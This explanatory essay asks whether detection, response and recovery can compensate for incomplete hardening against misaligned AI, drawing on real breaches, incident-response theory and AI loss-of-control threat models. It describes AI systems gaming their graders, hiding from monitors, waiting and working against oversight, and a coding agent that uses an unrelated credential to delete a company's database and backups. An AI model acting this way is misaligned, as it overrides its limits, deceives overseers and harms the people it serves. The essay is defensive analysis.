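# Detection, response and recovery as substitutes for complete security against misaligned AI

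## What does it mean to rely on detection, response and recovery?

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Defenders can guard against one by hardening, which means removing weaknesses or adding barriers so that attacks fail. They can also accept that some attacks will succeed, and focus on noticing intrusions early, stopping them and repairing the damage. Organisations that face human intruders do both. The balance matters more with AI, because nobody can remove every weakness that a very capable system might use, and good detection, response and recovery might make it unnecessary to try.

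AI systems can become misaligned without a malicious designer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI, describes two ways this can happen in training. Developers may give a system a goal that only approximates what they want. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at persuading the people who graded them, but their answers were correct no more often. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from its training data. Researchers trained one to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the system still headed for the old spot.

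Such mistakes matter more in an agent, which is an AI model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent with the wrong goal can do harm directly, before anyone checks its work, whereas somebody may catch a chatbot's bad text before acting on it.

### What complete hardening would demand

To shut a misaligned AI out completely, defenders would have to find and fix every exploitable flaw in every program it could reach, and make every password and access key useless if stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists persuasion among the capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control, so every employee with useful access would also have to resist a patient and well-informed manipulator. An AI could also order a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory able to make it, so every such laboratory would have to recognise the order and refuse it. Defenders would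 have to finish all of this before the attack, and maintain it as people installed new software and hired new staff.

Even known security holes tend to stay open. In October 2023 a criminal gang broke into the British Library, stole about 600 gigabytes of files and wrecked many of its servers. The British Library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024) concludes that the gang most likely got in with stolen credentials for a privileged account, through a server that did not require a second proof of identity at log-in. The Library had introduced that second check for email and other cloud services in 2020, but left out its own servers for reasons of practicality and cost, and recorded the gap as a risk. It had also noticed that outside contractors' access was becoming hard to manage, and had planned a review for 2024.

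Official guidance treats this as normal. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, starts from the premise that organisations have no direct control over an adversary's techniques and can be sure only that another incident will happen.

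### The incident-response cycle

In that guide, an event is anything observable on a computer system, such as a log-in or a software update. An incident is an occurrence that endangers information or a system without lawful authority, or breaks the law or the organisation's security rules. A large organisation has to pick out the few incidents from a vast number of events.

The guide's 2012 edition arranged the work as a cycle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; then a review whose lessons feed the next round of preparation. Nelson and colleagues have since regrouped these phases under broader headings, but the older names still describe what people do. A break-in at Capita, a British outsourcing company with about 34,500 employees, illustrates each phase. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reconstructed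 the break-in almost minute by minute in its *Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice*.

Preparation is what an organisation does beforehand, such as installing monitoring software, backing up data, writing procedures, and deciding who has the authority to disconnect or shut down a system. Capita had a security operations centre, software that raised alerts, and a target time for answering them.

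Detection means recognising that an attack is under way or has happened. At 07:52 on 22 March 2023 a Capita employee's device downloaded a malicious file, probably without the employee knowing. The company's software raised a high-priority alert eight minutes later. At about 08:50 the operations centre received a further alert that it had missed its target response time. At 12:21, before anyone had dealt with the original device, the intruder logged on to another machine with a domain administrator account, which carries broad powers over a network.

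In security, dwell time is how long an intruder is present before being detected. Capita's dwell time was eight minutes if an unread alert counts as detection, and about 58 hours if a person has to act on the alert. The longer figure is the useful one because no one had recognised the attack when the software raised the alert.

Response is everything defenders do to stop an attack they have detected, from deciding what to do to containing and removing the intruder. Containment means stopping an intruder from spreading or doing further harm, even if it is still present. At 18:07 on 24 March the operations centre quarantined the infected device, ran anti-virus software on it and changed the user's password. By then the intruder held an administrator's account, so these steps, which would have been reasonable against an intruder confined to one machine, did not contain it. Over the next four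 days it explored the network and moved through it. On 28 March staff noticed suspicious activity on three more devices and took them offline. At 09:22 the next morning Capita declared a major incident, and at 17:26 the intruder began copying data out. It took about 975 gigabytes, and the theft affected more than 6.6 million personal records.

Eradication means removing every foothold, stolen credential and copy, so that the attack does not resume. Capita had cleaned individual machines while the intruder kept access to the rest. In the early hours of 31 March, the intruder released ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files to extort payment, and forced a password reset on 59,359 accounts.

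The timings also illustrate what security theory calls the critical detection point, the last point in an attack at which detection still leaves enough time to stop it. Capita declared its major incident eight hours before the first data left, but that was too late to stop the theft, so the critical detection point had already passed. This point depends on the defender as much as on the attacker. A team that can contain an intruder in one hour can still stop an attack if it detects the intruder seven hours later than a team that needs eight.

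Recovery means restoring damaged systems and data to working order. Capita had most of its systems back by 6 April, 99% of them by 17 May and the rest by mid-June. It told the regulator, the ICO, that it had suffered no permanent loss of availability. The ICO agreed to record this, but added in a footnote that the data had lost its confidentiality. Restoring data from a backup does not reverse that loss. Capita eventually admitted liability and accepted a £14 million penalty, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025).

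Unlike Capita, the British Library responded fairly quickly, but the attack still succeeded. An intruder appeared on the Library's network at 23:29 on 25 October 2023, and monitoring software blocked the suspicious activity within the hour. The security manager saw the alert at 01:15, extended the block, scanned for weaknesses and watched the logs. Colleagues then examined the logs in detail, found nothing obviously malicious, reset the password and unblocked the account the same day. At 01:30 on 28 October, 440 gigabytes of data left the Library's network. Staff discovered the attack six hours later, when one of them could not access the network.

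Unblocking that account was an understandable mistake, because most security teams spend their days investigating alerts about harmless events. The false alarm rate, the share of harmless events that a detector flags, strongly affects how seriously people take the next warning.

The Library's case also shows that recovery takes more than backups. It had secure copies of its digital collections but nowhere to restore them, because the attackers had destroyed the servers. More than four months later it was still rebuilding. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery usually took a day or two when the previous edition of their guide came out, and now often takes weeks or months. The Library's reading rooms and exhibitions stayed open throughout, and its payroll, which ran on outside cloud systems, continued as usual. The capacity to absorb a successful attack, keep essential functions going and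 recover is called resilience.

### Loss of control

The gravest outcome of an AI escaping oversight is usually called loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". If regaining control is extremely costly, defenders can still follow the incident-response cycle, though containing the system might mean switching off networks or power that people depend on. If it is impossible, there is no recovery phase, because the harm is irreversible and no later response can undo it. Extinction is the clearest example of irreversible harm, and permanent loss of human control is another. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its response framework on this distinction and notes that an "impossible"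 case need not end in extinction but would lock in its outcome indefinitely.

Other definitions draw the line less sharply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes AI systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". This is closer to what responders would know during an emergency. They could tell that they had no clear path back, but they might learn only afterwards, if at all, whether one existed. The Singapore wording also covers people who passively cede control by relying on AI too much. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes this from cases where a system actively undermines its overseers. An incident-response team is built for the active kind, and has no intruder to quarantine when people gradually come to rely on AI too much.

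The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that an active loss of control would require a system capable of undermining human control, a tendency to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible. Among those who do not, some argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities, and others argue that monitoring will identify dangerous behaviour and prevent it. Part of the optimism about AI risk therefore already depends on detection and response working. In February 2026 the report judged that AI systems of the time fell well short of the necessary abilities. That judgement became less reassuring in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

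### How strong a claim?

Relying on detection, response and recovery can mean different things. The strongest claim, (a), is that they can replace hardening. Weak defenses would then be tolerable, provided defenders always noticed an intruder and removed it before it did serious harm. Defenders would no longer have to search endlessly for flaws, but the claim would have to hold for every kind of attack, including those that do their harm at the moment of the break-in.

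A more modest version, (b), is that detection, response and recovery can make up for part of the hardening that defenders fail to achieve. The closest argument in the literature is in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024). They argue that controls on AI models will always have gaps, because some developers release models without safeguards, small teams can strip safeguards out cheaply, and thieves may steal the models themselves. They conclude that society should also reduce the harm that a given AI capability does once it has spread, by avoiding dangerous uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. For example, a company could reduce the harm from AI-written emails that trick staff into giving up their passwords by making staff contact details harder to find, training people to spot the emails, and planting false documents on its servers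 so that a successful theft is worth less.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion essay, supports the argument with the history of road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. This is encouraging evidence that society can live with a dangerous technology, but road accidents happen one at a time, and society survives each one and can learn from it.

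The paper also supports (b) less directly than it may seem to. Training staff to resist deceptive emails and restricting who can open sensitive files are both hardening, in the sense used here. Only some of the measures that Bernardi and colleagues recommend come after an attack has succeeded, and they present them all as a complement to safeguards on models, not a replacement.

The most cautious version, (c), is that detection, response and recovery help only where hardening is already strong. One reason, from Gruetzemacher, is that security engineering done in advance can close off an AI's options, so that responders face an extremely damaging situation rather than an irreversible one. The same thing happened on a small scale at the British Library, where one piece of software stopped ransomware from running on laptops and desktop computers while older defences on the servers failed. What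 the Library could still use the next morning depended heavily on defences it had installed, or neglected to install, years before.

If version (b) is right, a poorly hardened organisation that invests heavily in monitoring and emergency teams should see its losses fall noticeably. If (c) is right, its losses should hardly change, because intruders will get in too often and move too fast for anyone to keep up. Versions (a) and (b) differ on whether some targets need strong barriers however good the response becomes.

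Experience with human intruders is not enough to answer these questions. The attackers at Capita and the British Library took days and set off alarms, and their victims could rebuild. A misaligned AI might act faster than people can decide what to do. It might hide, or behave well and wait, so that no alarm sounds. And it might need to succeed only once, if nobody can undo the result.

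## Why might defenders succeed without closing every hole?

Getting into a network is usually only the start of an attack. At Capita, nine days passed between the first malicious file and the ransomware, and anything the intruder did in that time could have exposed the attack. The argument that defenders can tolerate unfixed flaws depends on this delay. Defenders can miss much of what an intruder does during it and still stop the attack, because the intruder has to keep succeeding.

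### The intruder's dilemma

Defenders have to protect every machine because an intruder needs to find only one weak one. Security specialists often call this the defender's dilemma. Suppose an organisation has 100 computers, and each independently has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that a particular intruder can exploit. The chance that none has such a flaw is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the intruder has about a 63% chance of getting in.

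The incident-response specialist Richard Bejtlich (2009) argued in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* that attackers face a corresponding problem, because once an intruder is inside, defenders need to detect only one sign of it to begin responding. Even a single compromised machine offers many such signs to someone who knows where and when to look. The intruder leaves more of them as it spreads, so the bigger the incident, the more likely somebody is to notice. At Capita, for example, staff spotted three more suspicious devices only after the intruder had begun to move around.

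Defenders can have a good chance of noticing an attack even if they miss most of its steps. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, and the defenders have a 10% chance of noticing each one, independent of the others. The chance that they miss all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so they have about a 65% chance of noticing the attack. If their chance of noticing each step were 20%, they would catch about 89% of attacks.

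The organisation with 100 computers could add this monitoring. Assuming it stops every intruder it notices, an attack succeeds only if the intruder gets in (63%) and then stays hidden through all ten steps (35%), a combined chance of 22%. To do as well by hardening alone, the organisation would have to cut the risk on every computer from 1% to about 0.25%.

The calculation makes assumptions that favor the defenders. It treats the ten chances of detection as independent, although detectors may share a blind spot and fail together. It also counts an alarm at the last step as a success, even if it comes too late to stop the attack. Someone also has to interpret the alarm correctly. At the British Library, for example, software flagged the intruder within the hour, but the staff who investigated restored the account's access.

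Defenders also need to see what is happening on their network. Bejtlich concedes that this is often beyond a security team's control, because other departments own the computers. He hoped that the intruder's dilemma would help such teams argue for better access. Five years later, Andreas Lindh called similar claims about detection "somewhat utopic" in *APT* (2014), a post to a security mailing list. Much network traffic is encrypted, so an organisation has to decrypt it to look for threats. Lindh, a working defender, guessed that about 10% of organisations did so, and thought even that was probably far too high. His guess is old, but any loss of visibility lowers the chance of detection. If the defenders can see only three of the ten steps, their chance of noticing the attack falls from 65% to 27%.

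Bejtlich still thought that networks needed hardening, so his version of the argument applies only to those that are already reasonably well built. A month after the original post, Bejtlich (2009), in *The Problem with Automated Defenses*, described response teams as "exception handlers" for whatever falls through the cracks. He wrote that they get into trouble when the cracks are "the size of the Grand Canyon" and they spend their time on intrusions that ordinary good practice should have stopped.

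### Layers whose failures multiply

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) applies similar reasoning to the survival of humanity. It describes three layers of defence that a catastrophe would have to break through to cause extinction. Prevention corresponds roughly to hardening and makes the catastrophe less likely to happen. Response, which includes detection, makes the damage less likely to grow to a global scale. Resilience, which has a narrower meaning here than in computer security, makes a global catastrophe less likely to end in extinction, for example because some people live in remote places or have years of stored food.

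The probability of extinction from a given risk is then

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, g is the chance that it becomes global once it has got past prevention, and e is the chance that it kills everyone once it has become global. Halving any one of the three halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should look for the layer whose failure rate they can halve most often for their money, and ignore how many percentage points each measure saves.

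Under this formula, defenders can make up for a weaker layer by strengthening another. As an invented example with only two layers, suppose hardening fails against 20% of attacks and response fails against 30% of those that get through. Then 6% of attacks succeed (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). If hardening gets worse and fails against 40% of attacks, defenders can keep the total at 6% by improving response until it fails against only 15% of those that get through. With no hardening at all, response could fail against at most 6% of attacks to keep the same total.

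This is the best argument for claim (b), that detection, response and recovery can make up for part of the missing hardening. It is a weaker argument for claim (a), that they can replace hardening altogether. Defenders tend to make the easiest improvements first, so each further halving takes more work than the last, and an organisation that gave up on hardening would need the halvings that take the most work.

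The trade also assumes that a response team does no worse when hardening slips, and Bejtlich's warning suggests that it would. If hardening fails twice as often, the team has twice as many intrusions to handle. Its failure rate might then rise from 30% to, say, 40%, and 16% of attacks would succeed. Against human attackers, though, weak hardening tends to lower the team's failure rate, because it lets in more amateurs, who are easier to catch. A misaligned AI that could have beaten strong hardening would be no easier to catch when hardening is weak. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out such interactions between layers.

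They generally advise spending heavily on all three layers if the total budget is large, because returns diminish in each. The exception is a layer that is almost certain to fail. A large asteroid strike would cause global damage almost at once, so g is close to 1 and money spent on lowering it is mostly wasted. That money would do more good if spent on finding and deflecting asteroids, or on securing food supplies. Much of the disagreement about misaligned AI is about whether it resembles the asteroid in this respect. On this model, someone who believes that no response could stop a very capable AI should put the money into prevention and survival.

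Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss an AI that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. They classify it mainly as a "leverage" risk, in which the damage grows enormously in a few steps and responders get few chances to intervene. They allow that it might instead be a "cascading" risk, which grows through many smaller steps, as an epidemic does, and normally gives responders more opportunity to intervene. For cascading risks, they recommend detecting damage early, acting on it sooner, and keeping response plans where the catastrophe won't make them inaccessible, which means not storing the plan for a power cut on a computer.

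They also point out that an intelligent adversary can work out how people plan to survive and act against those plans. An asteroid cannot do this, so g and e stay the same while people prepare for it. A misaligned AI could raise both by studying the preparations, so the failure rate a team measures in exercises might be lower than the rate in a real attack.

### Applying the argument to AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to claiming that layered defences would cope with a misaligned AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that organisations give a technology important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners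 would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let such a system make important decisions.

A cleverer system might behave well until it had enough power to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers can inspect a model's internals and use AI to help detect deceptive AI. Many defences, such as financial controls and safety regulations, lie outside the AI system. A system that had fooled its developers would still face the intruder's dilemma across society, because it would have to get past a bank's checks on large payments and then the checks of every other institution it needed.

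Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to make resilience the centre of their AI policy. Their definition of resilience includes steps taken before anything goes wrong, so it overlaps with hardening. They think some measures would help whatever happens with AI, including a stronger free press, more technical expertise in government, early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

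They also favour releasing AI models openly and dividing regulation among several bodies, so that no single failure is decisive. They admit that these measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice is hard to follow for open release, the most important of these measures, because a developer cannot recall a model once other people have copies.

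The main objection to relying on detection, response and recovery is that there may be too little time for them to work. The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can keep it safe by controlling it without also getting its goals right. These two claims are connected, because organisations that adopt AI gradually can learn from small failures and add controls as they go. If they hand over important work within months, a misaligned system may hold a senior role before anyone has seen it misbehave. Resilience also takes time to build, and governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

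Bernardi and colleagues divide responses to AI harm into avoidance, defence and remedy, and apply this scheme to a slow loss of control. In their example, companies, governments and armies come to rely on AI for important decisions because it seems to make them better, until no person can oversee the results. To avoid this, governments could restrict automation in high-stakes work until a system had proved itself, much as they require trials of new medicines. To defend against it, they could require human approval for the gravest decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, and have auditors check other decisions before anyone acted on them. As a remedy, an agency could remove a harmful AI from its position, much as competition authorities break up companies.

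All of this assumes an AI with an official role that somebody can take away. Bernardi and colleagues' discussion of terrorists who use AI to attack power grids is more relevant to an AI that breaks into systems. The remedies they describe include backup power for hospitals and practice in restarting the grid. A hospital generator works equally well whether a terrorist or an AI has cut the power, so defenders who invest in recovery do not have to predict who will attack them or how. Bernardi and colleagues present these measures as illustrations and make no claims about their merits. They also warn that some harm may become permanent if it goes unchecked even briefly.

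In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson of RAND, an American policy research organisation, reaches a similar position by drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in some technologies, however good their safety devices. These systems have so many interacting parts that nobody can foresee every combination of failures, and so little slack that one failure sets off the next before anyone understands it. Jackson expects AI agents to add to both problems, because companies are putting them into systems that are already complicated and the agents act fast.

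He proposes measures he calls firebreaks. A company can limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour, so that an error does not become thousands of orders. A person who lets an agent manage their money can keep a second account that the agent cannot access. Operators of power and communications networks can preserve the ability to run them by hand, though this costs money in normal times. Most of these measures work before anyone knows what caused an incident.

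Perrow's theory also indicates where this will be hard. The lack of slack that lets an accident spread also makes recovery difficult. Resilience therefore depends on restoring slack, but companies buy AI agents largely to remove it. Jackson's claim is accordingly limited. He sets aside the most extreme scenarios and says he is not arguing against prevention, only that "prevention alone is not enough".

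In May 2026, before Jackson's paper came out, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom turned part of this thinking into practical advice in *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. They tell organisations to assume that AI agents may behave unexpectedly, and to plan for this by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They also say organisations should be able to return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well, and should require a person's approval for actions that would be hard to reverse.

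One of the agencies' scenarios shows why reversibility matters. A company gives an agent permission to install security updates and, for convenience, lets it change files almost anywhere. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and tidy up the firewall logs. The agent installs the update and deletes the logs. The company can undo a faulty update, but the logs may have been its only record of an intrusion, and without them nobody can detect or investigate one. The agencies advise organisations to have a person review any request to delete logs before it is carried out, and to run agents where they cannot alter the logs.

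Those precautions are barriers, as is most of the guidance, which calls for narrow permissions, strong authentication, separation between agents, and basic security measures in place before agents are used. The agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Like the optimists, they expect failures, but they limit what an agent can reach so that failures stay small enough to reverse. This position is closer to claim (c), that response and recovery help only where hardening is already strong.

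### Living with insecure software

Optimists can also point out that society has survived decades of running on insecure software. A 2009 post on Bejtlich's blog includes the remark that some people who break into systems for a living are so gloomy that a listener wonders why the internet "hasn't totally collapsed already". They had reason to be gloomy. Vinh Nguyen recounts in *Scaling Intelligence* that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. Banks, hospitals and governments had been depending on that software all along.

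Attackers have used such flaws to do serious damage. Bernardi and colleagues mention that state hackers cut power to Ukrainian cities and disrupted Iran's nuclear programme, and that others have stolen large sums of money and sensitive government information. None of these attacks brought down a society. Capita had its systems back within three months. Optimists take this to mean that the number of holes is a poor guide to the amount of harm, because people notice attacks, repair the damage and carry on.

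Another explanation is that the attackers did not want to bring society down. Most of them were after money or secrets. A ransomware gang needs victims who can still pay and a financial system that can move the payment. A spy needs the target's network to keep running in order to collect more secrets. A government that blacks out a foreign city risks retaliation against its own power grid. Recovery is much easier when the attacker has reasons to stop, and we cannot tell from the historical record how much of society's survival was due to the defenders and how much to the attackers' limited aims.

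Human attackers have also been short of skilled labour, so they exploited only the most rewarding flaws, and many others stayed open without causing harm. AI is already easing that shortage. Nguyen describes an espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Chinese state-backed hackers had an AI model do 80 to 90% of the work against about thirty targets. The hackers' aims were still human and limited, but they needed far fewer people to pursue them.

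Like a ransomware gang, a misaligned AI might have a reason to limit the damage it does, at least for a time. It would run on chips and electricity that people supply, so wrecking the economy early on would endanger it too. That gives defenders some grounds for hope. However, the AI would only need the power stations to keep running, and the people who run them would not have to stay in charge. If it ever became able to maintain the stations by itself, it would no longer have this reason for restraint, whereas a ransomware gang will always need someone to pay the ransom.

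## How fast must detection and response be?

Defenders who have a 10% chance of noticing each step of a ten-step attack will notice about 65% of attacks, but some of them too late to stop. Whether defenders can stop an attack they have noticed depends on how long the attacker still needs and how long they take to react.

### Time-based security

Winn Schwartau, an American security writer, built a theory of network defence around this race in *Time-based security explained* (1998). His rule is that a system is secure if

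P > D + R

where P is how long its barriers hold, D is the time defenders take to detect an attack, and R is the time they take to react and stop it. Suppose a burglar needs 30 minutes to cut into a vault. If the alarm sounds after one minute and guards arrive ten minutes later, the vault is safe, because 30 is more than 11.

In a later article, Schwartau applied the rule to a jewellery shop with a plate-glass window. Robbers can get in with one hammer blow, so P is zero. The sensors detect the break-in within a second, and the robbers assume they have two minutes before the police come. The shop is therefore exposed for 121 seconds, and its owner can work out how much they could steal in that time and insure against that loss.

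Schwartau thought most computer networks would delay an attacker more like a window than a vault. Administrators misconfigure their defences, new flaws appear daily, and nobody can measure how long a network's barriers would hold. He advised defenders to assume that protection time (P) is zero and work on detection time (D) and reaction time (R). In his imaginary network, an excellent detector notices any known attack in ten seconds. Notifying somebody takes two more minutes, that person takes five minutes to reach a keyboard, and the repair takes two, for a total of nine minutes and ten seconds. He admitted that he chose the five-minute figure to avoid embarrassing his audiences. He wrote that notification alone can take 64 hours, which is the time from 5 p.m. on a Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

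Newer evidence supports part of his pessimism about barriers. *M-Trends 2026* (Jurgen Kutscher, 2026) summarises the year's break-ins investigated by Google's security company Mandiant. It estimates that attackers start using a flaw an average of seven days before the software's maker releases a fix. Installing every fix on the day it comes out does not protect an organisation during that week.

In an article for Times Higher Education, Schwartau concluded that faster detection and reaction mean "we can rely less on the unmeasurable protection process". His own formula counts against the stronger claim (a), that detection and response can replace hardening. D and R are never zero, so a system with no barriers never meets the condition, and its defenders can only shorten the exposure. That is enough for a jeweller whose losses grow with every minute and who can bear two minutes' worth, but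 not for someone guarding against an attack that does all its harm in the first second. Defenders always need some hardening against such an attack, to delay it long enough for detection and response to work.

P also depends on the attacker. At Capita, staff had almost five days between acting on the first alert and the first theft of data, but still failed to contain the intruder. The intruder probably took much of that time because it was exploring an unfamiliar network by hand. A faster intruder would have reduced P even with the same barriers in place.

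### The critical detection point

Detection is usually a matter of chance. Sensors may miss an intruder at the fence and catch it at the door. Schwartau's formula assumes a known delay before detection, so it can't be used to calculate how likely the defenders are to win.

Engineers who design security for nuclear sites have a method for judging whether detection and response are fast enough. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), course material from a US government nuclear laboratory, treats an attack as a path with a series of obstacles. Each obstacle has a chance of revealing the attacker and takes some time to get through. The critical detection point is the last place on the path where the guards' response time is less than the time the attacker still needs. The probability of interruption is the chance that the defenders detect the attacker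 at least once at or before that point, because guards responding to a later alarm would arrive too late.

Suppose each step of the ten-step attack takes an hour, defenders can notice a step only as it starts, and they need just under six hours to respond. An attack first noticed at the fifth step has six hours left to run, which is just enough time to stop it, but one first noticed at the sixth has only five. Defenders must therefore notice one of the first five steps, and the probability of interruption is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

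Now suppose that an AI takes six minutes over each step, and the whole attack lasts an hour. The responders cannot stop it even if they notice the first step, so the probability of interruption is zero. They would have to respond in just under 36 minutes to raise that probability back to 41%.

| Response takes just under | Chance of interruption, one-hour steps | Chance of interruption, six-minute steps |
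|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 65% | 65% |
| 36 minutes | 65% | 41% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 10% |
| 6 hours | 41% | 0% |

Better detection doesn't help if the response is too slow. If the defenders doubled their chance of noticing each step to 20%, a team that takes six hours to respond would interrupt 67% of the slow attacks but still none of the fast ones. For the organisation with 100 computers, monitoring cut an intruder's chance of success from 63% to 22% when every alarm came in time to stop the attack. With a six-hour response, the slow attacker succeeds 37% of the time, but the fast one still succeeds 63% of the time, the same as without monitoring.

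Hardening can restore the lost time, but its effect depends on where defenders put it. Suppose they can add one barrier that delays an attacker by three hours. Adding it to the first step of the slow attack leaves the chance of interruption at 41%, because an alarm at that step already left enough time to respond. Adding it to the tenth step raises the chance to 57%, because alarms at the sixth, seventh and eighth steps then leave enough time too. A six-hour barrier at the last step would raise the chance to 65% even against the fast attacker, provided that the attacker could not get through it sooner. That requires something like a time lock rather than a password, which an AI may guess or steal much faster than a person would.

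Sandia's fuller model, EASI (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption), allows for variation in how long attackers and guards take. *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness* (Gordon and Wyss, 2005) quotes the security engineer Mary Lynn Garcia, who describes EASI as a simple tool for testing how changes in detection, delay, response and communication affect the result along one path. Analysts enter average times and a spread around them, which the software sets at roughly 30% of the average. If the guards and the attacker are due to finish at the same moment, EASI gives the guards a roughly even chance of stopping the attack, while the simpler method assumes they fail.

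Garcia's appendix, *EASI Model*, also separates detecting an attacker from alerting the people who can respond. Gordon and Wyss add that somebody must assess the alarm correctly. They do not count an alarm as a detection if a security officer ignores it.

Responders who arrive in time must also defeat the attacker. Sandia therefore multiplies the probability of interruption by the probability of neutralisation, the chance that the guards then overcome the attacker. If responders interrupt 41% of attacks and win four out of five of those encounters, they stop only 33% of attacks. Sandia then rates the whole site by its weakest path, assuming the attacker will find it.

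That last assumption is hard to meet on a computer network. A nuclear site has a limited number of doors, and engineers can time how long each takes to cut through. Nobody can list every path through a large company's software, let alone time an AI that has not yet attacked it. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing defences but much less useful as forecasts. In Gordon and Wyss's study, an attacker who had hacked the controlling network could switch off the sensors and locks connected to it, removing the chances of detection and the delays they provide.

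### How fast attackers move now

An intruder's "breakout time" is how long they take to get from the first machine to a second. The *Global Threat Report* from the security company CrowdStrike (2026) gives an average of 29 minutes for the criminal intrusions the company saw in 2025. The fastest took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the thieves began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. The intruder at Capita had taken about four and a half hours to reach a second machine.

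Breakout time is shorter than P because an intruder that has reached a second machine usually has more to do. After breakout, defenders can no longer solve the problem by disconnecting one computer. Schwartau's imaginary team, which needs nine minutes and ten seconds, would act before the average criminal reached a second machine, but the four-minute thief would already be taking data. In the 27-second case, the intruder would have reached another machine before anyone received the notification.

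Detection often takes far longer than any of this. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans hired as remote IT workers under false identities. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the attack from the attackers, usually through a ransom demand, when it was too late to stop it.

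Mandiant also reports that gangs that specialise in breaking in now pass their access to a second gang in a median of 22 seconds, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of the year's investigations. They are quick because the first gang installs the second gang's tools during the break-in, but the second gang may not use them for some time. Still, defenders can no longer assume that a minor infection will stay minor overnight.

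Both companies sell protection against fast attackers, and neither has a random sample. CrowdStrike's average covers only criminals who reached a second machine, so it leaves out government spies. Mandiant's median dwell time covers only the cases it was hired to investigate. Organisations that caught an intruder in an hour had little reason to call, which makes the median longer than it would be for all intrusions. Intrusions that nobody has found are also missing, which makes it shorter.

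Human gangs, some using AI tools, reached these speeds. CrowdStrike links the acceleration to AI. Mandiant is more cautious and says that most successful intrusions in 2025 still resulted from human and organisational failures. There is less evidence about systems that attack by themselves. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cite tests from April 2026 in which two AI models completed a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human help, though the simulated networks were small and weakly defended. They expect agents to shorten almost every phase of an attack, including the months that skilled groups now spend preparing.

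They also expect agents to attack thousands of targets at once, which would slow the defenders. If six alarms reach an analyst together and each takes 20 minutes, the last one waits an hour and 40 minutes before the analyst opens it. An AI that attacked many parts of an organisation at once could therefore lengthen R as well as shorten P.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

An accident on 24 April 2026 shows how little time an agent may leave for a response. A coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes reservation and customer-record software for car-rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, according to founder Jer Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. When a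 credential failed to match, it searched for another, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held both the database and its backups at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

Crane had created that credential to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete data. Railway did not ask for confirmation before the deletion. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is fast detection compared with Mandiant's cases but was about 66 times too slow to stop the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still had not told him whether it could recover anything. He restored a three-month-old copy and spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records while their customers waited at the counter.

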